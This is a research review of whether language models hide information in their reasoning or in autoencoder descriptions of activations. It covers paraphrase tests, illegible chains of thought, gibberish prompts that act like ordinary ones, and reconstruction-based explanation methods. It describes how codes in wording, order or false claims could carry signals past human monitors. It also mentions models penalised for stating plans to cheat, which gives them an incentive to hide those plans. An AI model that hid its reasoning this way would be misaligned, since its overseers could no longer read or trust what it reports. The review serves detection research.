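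The paraphrase may also keep the hidden code. In a problem about the corners of a rectangle, the paraphraser put each calculation on one line but kept the equations in the same order, so any information carried by their choice or order would have survived. The Opus 4.6 card describes a new paraphraser prompt that makes it copy large stretches of the original less often than Roger's prompt did, but doesn't report how much copying remains.

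One commenter worried that a paraphraser from the same model family might have learned the same code and kept it in the paraphrases. Roger said he would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise and preserve a code used by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying, but said he had struggled to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long texts.

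Information hidden in the meaning is harder to deal with. A model might justify an answer it was already likely to give with plausible reasons that aren't the real ones, and a faithful paraphrase would keep those reasons. Roger was more worried about this than about codes in the wording, though he guessed that current models did little of either.

Two effects could also cancel out. The paraphraser tidies the text and makes its style more uniform, which might make it easier to learn from than the original. If the student gained 3 points from this but lost 3 because paraphrasing removed a code, the scores would be equal. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, but comparing two total scores can't rule it out.

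The test also can't show whether a code helped the original model during its training. A model might use a code to find better solutions and still write enough of each solution in plain English for a student to learn from that alone, so both students would do well. Roger observes that it would be strange for a code to be useful for discovering solutions but unnecessary once a model has learned them.

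Finally, a result that holds for maths may not hold for other tasks. Roger chose maths because reasoning helps a lot with it and companies do so much reinforcement learning on it, so a code that arises from training should show up there. A commenter replied that training puts little pressure on a model to develop a code unless it limits the length of the model's reasoning. Roger answered that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training did include some control over length, which he thought was enough to rule out models quickly abandoning English for something shorter. But his experiment used only reasoning generated with a fairly generous length limit, and he agreed that tighter limits were worth testing.

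Pressure to hide something may matter more than pressure to be brief. Penalising a model for writing that it intends to cheat gives it an incentive to express the plan in a form developers won't notice. Roger agreed that a model trained under that kind of pressure would be more interesting to study than one solving maths problems. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise the content of its models' reasoning, but the Opus 4.6 system card discloses that an error let that content affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. All of those episodes involved requests for long reports on topics related to misuse, which the maths test doesn't cover.

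A positive control would address several of these doubts. An experimenter could train a model to use a known code, as Liu and colleagues did, and apply the whole procedure to its reasoning. If the student trained on the originals learned the code and the student trained on paraphrases did not, a gap should appear between them. Neither Roger's experiment nor the two system cards report such a control, so it is unclear how large a code would have to be for this test to detect it.

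## Removing the parts of a text that people cannot read

Some reasoning models write passages that make no sense to people. Nobody can check whether a paraphrase of such a passage keeps its meaning, so researchers have tried removing these passages to see how much worse the model does. In one test the model did a lot worse, but the cut also removed readable text and ended the model's thinking early, so the loss doesn't show that the strange words carried information. Experiments on prompts that look like noise are easier to interpret because the researchers know what the noise stands for. Ordinary words scattered through these prompts seem to produce much of their effect.

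### Illegible reasoning in 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output.

Jose divided each piece of reasoning into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each one, with higher scores for less legible text. A chunk that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, and he considered anything above 5 hard to monitor. One chunk of R1's reasoning about a chemistry question scored 8. It included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" and then gave the answer, 2.

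Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible reasoning, though they all returned to normal language for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. Illegible text was more common late in the reasoning and on harder questions.

The result for R1 has not held up well. Jose used a copy of R1 hosted by a company called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a copy hosted by Novita.

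| Host of R1 | Mean illegibility | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (nostalgebraist) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of the reasoning from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where the reasoning from Targon's copy was least legible, with an average score of 7 or more, Targon's copy got 78% wrong and Novita's got 48% wrong. The most likely explanation is that Targon had set the model up badly and that this produced much of the gibberish. Jose found the argument convincing and said his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He thought his results for the Qwen models, which include QwQ, were less sensitive to the host, but he wasn't confident.

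The grading is also uncertain. Jose had heard that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits on what a model grader can detect. In a comment on Jose's post, its author said that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context.

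Faulty hosting can't explain all strange reasoning, since OpenAI's own o3 also writes phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy". Some of it becomes clearer with context. Jose notes that o3 calls the humans who oversee it "watchers", which a person would probably only realise after reading other examples. Legibility can also matter for readers that aren't human. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) consider reasoning that one model writes and another has to monitor or learn from.

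### Answering from the legible part

To test whether the strange text was useful, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning just before the first chunk that scored 6 or more and asked for an answer immediately. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. The result was similar with chunks of 500 characters, so the use of large chunks probably doesn't explain the increase.

He then sampled QwQ's reasoning 100 times for each question and checked whether the legible attempts were more often right. They were more often right on some questions and less often right on others. The correlation between legibility and correctness averaged 0.061, and a correlation that size accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation.

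So QwQ did much worse without the illegible part, yet attempts with more illegible text were about as good as attempts with less. These results are compatible because the first compares full reasoning with shortened reasoning, while the second compares full attempts with each other. Suppose QwQ gets 60% of questions right when it finishes its reasoning, whether the later part is legible or not, and 40% when it has to stop halfway. Cutting the illegible part then lowers accuracy by 20 points because the reasoning is left unfinished, even though legibility has no correlation with success.

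The cut also removed every legible word after the first illegible chunk. A commenter pointed out that all the useful steps could have been in those words rather than in the gibberish around them. In the R1 example, the cut would have removed the answer.

The near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret, because legible and illegible attempts at the same question can differ in other ways, such as length. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, QwQ was given complete pieces of reasoning to answer from. It answered correctly more often when the reasoning was less legible, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length.

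Jose considered whether illegible text was a useless side effect of training, words that trigger useful processing without stating any reasoning, or a compressed code. He thought a code was unlikely because the illegible attempts did no better than the legible ones. That result is evidence against a code that works better than English, but not against one that works equally well, which would be just as hard to monitor.

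### Prompts that look like noise

Nobody knows what QwQ's illegible text meant, if it meant anything. Other researchers have started from readable text and searched for gibberish that has the same effect, so they know what the gibberish is supposed to convey.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this with instructions to a model. They sampled 100 responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. Their search changed one token at a time, using the model's gradients to pick promising replacements. For an original prompt p\* and a substitute p, they measured the difference as

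d(p\*, p) = average of [log P(response | p\*) − log P(response | p)]

where the average is over responses to p\*. The result is zero if the two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses, and it grows as they diverge.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments that includes "cation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4 from the original prompt. GPT-4, which had seen the responses but not the prompt, guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. Across 100 prompts, the best searches started from GPT-4's guess, and the resulting gibberish was closer to the original prompt than the guess was in 92% of cases.

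The gibberish is still not fully equivalent to the original prompt. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 4.4 means that a typical response to the original is about 80 times less likely after the gibberish (e^4.4 ≈ 81). For GPT-4's guess, the factor is about 12 million. These factors apply to whole responses, so small differences at each word add up, and two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can be far apart on this scale.

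The gibberish also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues took 100 strings they had found using Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 rate whether each model's response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of the strings, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Since the models differ in their training and vocabulary, a quirk of Vicuna can't fully explain these results. But many of the strings contain readable parts of the original prompt, such as "data model for a driver", which any model could use.

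Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a different standard, counting gibberish as equivalent to a sentence if a model could translate it back. They began with the sentence's words in random order, added exclamation marks, and then changed tokens to make the correct translation more likely for two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The translations of the finished strings matched the original sentences exactly in 56% of cases on one dataset and 66% on the other.

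They then asked ordinary questions about the gibberish. One dataset contained facts about invented companies and people, which no model could know already. The other contained 100 simple maths problems. These are the average accuracies for five models that had played no part in the search:

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Simple maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
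| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Gibberish found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The models could answer many questions even from shuffled words. The search then added about 26 points on both datasets, so the finished strings helped more than a random arrangement of the same words. The gain might come from a feature that people can't see, but the search might also have put related words back together, which would help a person too. Duan and colleagues don't report testing either version on people, so the 26 points can't be used to measure features that people can't see.

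They report that the search worked much worse when they excluded the original words, so the gibberish depended heavily on words that a person could recognise. In one maths problem, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The gibberish version contains code fragments and the phrase "algebra dinner", but it also keeps the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms" and all three numbers, so a patient person might well work out that the answer is 49.

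### Deleting, replacing and shuffling tokens

Researchers test which parts of such strings matter by changing them and observing what the model does. The result depends on the kind of change.

Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. This changed the model's responses more for the gibberish prompts than for the original ones, which suggests that even the strange tokens mattered. They had expected to find a few important words among many useless ones. In a separate test, they restricted the search to tokens found in English text, which removed almost half the vocabulary. The resulting prompts were about as close to the originals as those found with the full vocabulary, so the search did not need the strange characters.

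Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, got more detailed results by testing the deletion and replacement of tokens separately. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, write exactly the same continuation as an ordinary text did. They could shorten 73% of these prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, without changing the continuation.

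They then tried 10,000 substitutes for each remaining token. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds, often with unrelated meanings, even though deleting the token would have changed the continuation. These tokens seem to act as fillers, where some token has to be in that position but it hardly matters which. Other tokens had few substitutes, usually close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace, probably because the continuation has to follow on from it.

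This helps explain why Melamed and colleagues found so few useless tokens. The marker for an unknown token is only one possible substitute, and an unusual one, so a token that looks essential when the marker replaces it might still have many harmless replacements.

Shuffling gave mixed results. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both the gibberish and the original and measured which change affected the responses more. The original was more sensitive to order in every pair with Pythia models, but in only 25% of pairs with Mistral-7B. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling almost completely changed the continuation even when they left the last token in place. This may be partly because tokens are often fragments of words, so shuffling them breaks words apart as well as changing their order.

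Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran the same tests on ordinary text. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens from the natural prompts, and shuffling the rest did as much damage as it had to the gibberish. The model seems to treat the two kinds of text in much the same way, so the sensitivity to order and the useless tokens are not evidence that gibberish works in some special way.

They also marked the tokens they thought mattered, after seeing each prompt and its continuation. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. So people can find some of the influential words, at least once they have seen the continuation.

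### What a loss of accuracy can mean

In all these tests, the experimenter changes one property of the text and attributes any loss to that property. This requires keeping everything else the same, which is the difficult part.

| Change | What stays the same | What else may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | the wording and order of the remaining text | content, length, familiarity |
| Replacement | length and the position of other words | content, plus any effect of the substitute |
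| Shuffling | the words and the length | grammar, whole words, who did what to whom |

Duan and colleagues' experiment shows how deletion can remove content. As a comparison for their gibberish versions of maths problems, they cut each problem to the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the shortened problems and 75% of the gibberish ones. But in the example they print, the shortened problem leaves out the number of arms on the seastar, so nobody could solve it. The low score is therefore weak evidence that models do better with gibberish than with broken English.

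A second comparison was more informative because it kept the remaining content the same and changed only the amount of noise. With random tokens added to the shortened problems, Llama-3-70B solved 28%, and the other three models' scores changed by at most 4 points in either direction. The noise itself therefore seems to have done little harm.

With a model's own reasoning, deletion also removes computation, which matters because even filler text can help some models. To separate this from lost content, an experimenter can compare several versions of the same reasoning. Suppose the accuracies are:

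- 80% with the original reasoning
- 78% with the illegible part restated in plain English at about the same length
- 65% with the illegible part replaced by filler of the same length
- 60% with the illegible part deleted

Deletion lowers the score by 20 points. Filler recovers 5 of them, which is the contribution of length. The plain version recovers another 13, which is the contribution of content that can be put into English. The remaining 2 points might depend on the original wording. An experimenter who compared only the original and the deletion might have attributed all 20 points to an unreadable code.

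Choosing the filler takes some care, since Baherwani and colleagues found that the wrong kind could ruin a model's accuracy by itself. Writing a plain version is harder still, because someone has to understand the text to restate it. Jose asked a Claude model to explain one illegible passage, and it only reported being confused. Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with the plain version.

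Even with a perfect set of comparisons, removing parts of a text can lower a model's accuracy because the result is unfamiliar, a problem that also complicated the paraphrase tests. Caleb Biddulph, commenting on Jose's post, described a model he had trained to assess loan applications. When he made it answer immediately, without reasoning first, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. He believed that the reasoning had been useless and that its absence had confused the model.

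### Retraining without the illegible text

Training can reduce this confusion. Duan and colleagues found that models trained on gibberish maths problems solved 31.8% of new ones, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the same problems in ordinary language. Since models can learn to read gibberish, they can presumably also learn to read text with the gibberish removed.

Biddulph therefore suggested removing the illegible words from a model's reasoning, or replacing them with dots, and training the model on the result. This is in effect Roger's training test with deletion in place of paraphrasing. Another commenter, who had run a paraphrase experiment of this kind, was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% for any of the models Jose studied. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose reasoning was as illegible as o3's, mainly because an editor would struggle to tell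 which words mattered. He had planned such an experiment but never ran it.

In *CLORE*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) came close to this test while trying to shorten reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they had a small language model edit the reasoning behind correct answers, deleting repetition, illegible or irrelevant text, and anything written after the solution was clear. They then trained the original model to prefer the edited version.

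With the edits, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output had an average accuracy of 52.3% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 52.2% without them, and its responses were 20% shorter. With another reinforcement-learning method, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.3%, and responses were again 20% shorter. Much of the deleted text was therefore unnecessary, or the model found another way to reach the same answers. But Wu and colleagues did not test the three kinds of deletion separately, so most of the reduction in length could have come from cutting repetition. Training also still rewarded correct answers, which would help the model replace anything useful it had lost.

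Researchers can also measure a step's importance without deleting any text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue its own reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. They measured the step's importance as the change in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked like similar attempts to check for a mistake, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

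The model continues only from text it wrote itself, so unfamiliarity isn't a problem. But this method compares a step with whatever the model would have written instead, so an essential step can score zero if the model nearly always writes something equivalent. Similarly, QwQ could need its illegible reasoning without doing better on the attempts that contained more of it.

Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading the reasoning. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. A model trained for the task did fairly well when the reasoning led to a wrong answer but poorly when it led to a right one. These results support Jose's worry that a model editing out whatever looks useless will sometimes delete a step that mattered, even in text that people can read.

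## Rewording descriptions of a model's internal activations

Duan and colleagues judged their gibberish by whether a model could translate it back, and Anthropic applies a similar standard to descriptions of what goes on inside a language model. For every token a model reads, each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that represents what the model has worked out so far. People can't read these numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reported training one model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder.

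Rewording the descriptions makes the activations rebuilt from them only slightly less accurate, so there is little sign that the wording contains a hidden code. But a description can produce an accurate reconstruction even when many of its claims are false. Paraphrasing doesn't expose false claims, because a faithful paraphrase repeats them.

### How the two models work

The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where one token would normally be. The verbalizer then writes a description of four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a final learned step turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original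 activation.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer described the activation at the end of that line as belonging to humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, and Claude went on to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The description also included quoted lines that were not in the prompt, such as one about painting in the summer.

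If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where the average covers many activations and the descriptions sampled for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

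FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5, and the descriptions reduce the error to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

FVE can replace accuracy in the basic measurement. Guessing the average activation without reading the description scores 0, so the share of the benefit lost is the fall in FVE divided by the original FVE. If a paraphrase lowered the FVE from 0.7 to 0.63, it would remove 10% of the benefit.

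### Why the text could mean something else

The loss compares two vectors, and the text that passes between the models doesn't appear in it. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "mouse" whenever it would have written "rabbit", and the reverse, with a reconstructor that has learned to swap the words back. People would get the wrong animal every time, but the loss would stay the same. This holds for any reversible code c. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then

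R(c⁻¹(c(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so minimising the loss gives the pair no reason to prefer plain English to a code.

The first stage of training favours English. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This supervised stage gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two models together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During joint training, a penalty discouraged large changes to how the verbalizer had learned to write.

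In some early experiments without the supervised start, FVE went up while the text became garbled, so the text conveyed more to the model reading it but was harder for people to read. Garbled text is easy to notice, but a signal carried by a few word choices in fluent text would be much harder to spot. The rewording tests are meant to detect such signals.

### What rewording does to the reconstruction

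Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the descriptions in several ways and measured FVE again.

| Change to the description | What it removes | Effect on FVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffling the bullet points | order of the passages | small drop |
| Paraphrasing | original wording | small drop |
| Translating into French | original wording and language | small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | contradictory claims, as well as wording | large drop |
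| Summarising in two or three sentences | much of the detail | large drop |

For shuffling, paraphrasing and translation, the gap did not widen as training went on. The gap at the start of joint training is a rough noise floor, because both models have learned only from Claude's summaries and the reward has had no time to produce a code. If the pair later learned to hide information in its wording, the drop in FVE from paraphrasing should grow as FVE rises. The French result is the most reassuring, since a translation replaces nearly every word.

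Shuffling the bullet points keeps the wording, and a paraphrase or translation can keep the order, so a signal repeated in both the wording and the order could survive any one of these changes. All three can also keep names, quotations and the choice of what to mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report a positive control, so it is unclear how large a code would have to be for these tests to detect it.

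They expected the coherence rewrites and summaries to lower FVE, since both remove information, and do not regard the drop as clear evidence of steganography. But a person may not have used the information that was removed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) print a description that shows how this could happen. The source text was about a Korean language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. Their verbalizer, trained for the model Qwen3-8B, placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. A person would see a mistake, and a coherent rewrite would keep one university at most. The reconstructor might do better with both, because two different American universities suggest the general idea of an American university.

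Nobody has shown that contradictions help in this way. The gap for coherence rewrites and summaries may also have grown late in training. If it did, a code could have been developing, or the descriptions could have contained more detail for the rewrites and summaries to remove.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives figures for a publicly released autoencoder that describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B. Its score measures how closely the direction of the vector rebuilt from a description matches that of the original activation. The score is 0 for a description of some other activation and 1 for a perfect match.

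| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor relies on the gist, and that a code in the surface form would show the opposite pattern. The paraphrase result supports this conclusion, although the 11% loss could come from the changed wording, lost content or an unfamiliar style. The last row is weaker evidence because masking the content words would destroy both the gist and any code that depended on which content words the verbalizer chose. Only a code in the layout or in small words like "the" and "of" would survive.

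The reconstructor was also trained on a particular kind of text. When Dingeto gave it the passage that had produced the activation, instead of a description, the score was only 0.27. He thinks the unfamiliar style explains part of the low score, but not most of it. A paraphrase that kept the familiar layout of short passages would avoid much of the problem.

Denamganaï also tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations. He measured how far rewriting a description moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the distance between the original reconstruction and one made from another conversation's description. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved it by 0.021, and shuffling the words moved it by 0.152. Shuffling had about seven times the effect of paraphrasing in his test and about six times in Dingeto's, though the two tests used different scales.

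Denamganaï infers that any private convention must concern word order. But shuffling the words did just as much harm to the ordinary prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested, so the damage doesn't require a private convention.

The averages in his results hide some large changes. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, even though a judge model had rated them as keeping the meaning, and reading them didn't reveal which ones would do so. When both changed the same amount of text, the outside model's rewrites damaged the reconstruction more than the verbalizer's own substitutions did. The difference was 0.073 (standard error 0.034), so a small part of the reading may depend on which model chose the words. The outside model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that the autoencoder describes, and a less closely related paraphraser might have done more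 damage.

### Signs that the reconstructor reads plain English

Changing the meaning of a description on purpose gives more direct evidence. In the couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference between them to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. When they added it strongly enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, but its successes would be hard to explain if the reconstructor took "mouse" to mean something unrelated to mice.

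Another rewording test used a prompt that asked Claude for an odd number while a system message indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this doesn't show the activation was a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could have responded the same way. The experiment still suggests that the edited words had roughly their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor.

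According to Denamganaï's summary, Audrey Anurin gave descriptions written for one model to another model's reconstructor. They remained useful, but the switch erased the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private conventions could account for some of that loss, but so could differences in how the two models represent the same text. In that case, even an accurate description of one model's activation, free of private conventions, would describe the other's poorly.

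### What more training might do

Passing these tests provides little evidence about what would happen if an autoencoder were trained for longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and think it likely that with enough optimisation the process "would eventually degenerate into steganography", though they have not seen this happen in their own runs.

Training could lead the verbalizer to use a code that people cannot see, because an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and any code that recovered some of it would increase the reward. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same amount. As gains from plain English slow, training may favor a code more. The writing quality of the descriptions fell steadily during training. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the verbalizer's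 reward gave much better writing at the same FVE, so the decline depends partly on details of the method.

Dingeto found codes in a much smaller system. He trained a small network on 120,000 stories, each made by filling a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He then trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on its activations, starting with correct descriptions. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the verbalizer wrote "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror". The reconstruction scored 0.94 and got worse when he replaced "market" or "mirror" with another word. The false words therefore conveyed information about the activation to the reconstructor. Codes like this appeared in all five runs of the standard training.

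Paraphrasing would probably have missed these codes, because a faithful paraphrase such as "Mia has a mirror with her at the market" keeps both code words. The code is in the claims, as it was in the loan summaries that described the same facts favourably or unfavourably. Dingeto exposed it by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. In the slots that carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the words, and the new one on only 8% to 23%. The new reconstructor still depended on true claims, so it was not simply worse at reading.

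These results may not hold for large models. The template forced the verbalizer to name a place and an object even if it had little information about them, and the vocabulary was tiny. For the released Qwen autoencoder, Dingeto thinks the false details appear mostly because the activation doesn't contain the true ones.

Bazzani and Mossing trained several versions of an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tested them on tasks that resemble safety audits, but they did not repeat the rewording tests. All the scores improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became less helpful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem.

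A description can also produce a good reconstruction by copying the input. Because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early layers, it can recompute much of an activation from the text that produced it. A person reading the quotation can't work out the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions sometimes quoted sentences word for word, though the verbalizer's limit of about 500 tokens prevented it from copying the longer texts in full.

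One of Bazzani and Mossing's versions read activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. Its verbatim quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full version with its descriptions, so a short quotation could account for most of a high score. Paraphrasing may not test for this, because a paraphraser will often leave quotations as they are. In the example Denamganaï describes, the paraphrase changed four words and kept both quotations.

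### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A description can also mislead people without any code or copying. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction only tests whether a text is enough to pick out the right activation. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that set off the activation, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the claim with a false account of the model's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words happened to move the reconstructed vector.

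Denamganaï tested this with 40 conversations from the released Qwen autoencoder. When given a description, the reconstructor produced an output closest to the correct one of the 40 activations in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. He then had an outside model change a single claim in a description, such as changing a user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright compliance. For 35 conversations in which a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed, the reconstruction from the original description was closer to the activation than those from the altered versions only 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50%, and the 95% confidence interval is 47% to 73%.

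The altered descriptions were also almost exactly as good as the originals at picking out the right activation from the 40. The geometry helps explain why. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to that existing error. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, then

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

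and the error grows by only about 0.06 degrees, which is also what Denamganaï measured on average for descriptions with one false claim. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was more disturbed by the same claims in different words than by a false claim in nearly the same words.

This comparison could make the reconstructor look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. Verbalizers make many false claims, and in one of Dingeto's tests about 75% of the claims were false. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, changing "trademarks" to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and there would be no reason to expect the original to score better. But the comparison favors the reconstructor in another respect, because its output is checked against the true activation,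 which a person never has.

Dingeto reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05. This probably understates how many claims matter, because a check using a topic known to be in the activation succeeded only 28% of the time. When an earlier judge model made the edits, it often rewrote surrounding text too, which made dependence on individual claims look about seven times as common.

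Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the results for single descriptions were noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that closeness to the subject matters, and that true claims do better because they tend to be closest. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean royal records by naming a particular historical source, which indicated the passage's subject well even though the passage did not mention that source.

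Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that separates reconstruction from plausibility more sharply. They gave one autoencoder the usual supervised start and first trained another to make implausible claims. After joint training, the two reached FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. A judge model rated 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, down from 21% before joint training, and 0.7% of the second one's. Nobody has checked the judge's accuracy, but a tenfold difference in plausibility with almost no difference in FVE is strong evidence that a good reconstruction does not require believable text.

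Some descriptions contain facts that a person can read and check. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four models, with each copy fine-tuned to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave copies of the same model identical prompts that contained none of these words. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the verbalizer must have got the secret word from the activation, and it wrote that word in plain English.

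Such a check is possible because the experimenters chose the secret, but nobody knows whether Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect such a belief, such as by making test prompts more realistic, and found that the descriptions mentioned testing less often or equally often. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

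## Sensitivity to harmless rewording, and readers that ignore the explanation

When Dingeto paraphrased descriptions of activations, the reconstruction score fell by 11%. That drop is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor, which is how far the score would fall if the wording carried no hidden information. Most rewriting experiments don't measure it. A reader that ignores the explanation causes the opposite problem, because it shows no gap between the original and the paraphrase. Several recent studies have measured both problems, and both are large enough that a gap of two or three points often can't be interpreted without such measurements.

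### How far harmless rewording moves a score

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored explanations and their paraphrases. The explanations described features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of separate signals. One model reads up to ten texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common, such as algebraic equations. A second model uses the description to predict how the feature responds to other texts. Nobody had trained the two models to communicate, so there is little reason to suspect that they share a code.

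The researchers took about 260 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash wrote each description, paraphrased it three times and then acted as the reader for all four versions, always on the same texts. The versions were very close in meaning by an automatic measure, with an average similarity of 0.94 for Pythia and 0.95 for Apertus, where 1 means identical. The researchers scored each version in four ways:

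- For simulation, the reader predicts how strongly the feature responds, and the score is the correlation with the true responses.
- For detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- For fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted words in a text fit the description.
- For purity, it rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the feature responds most strongly to the clear cases.

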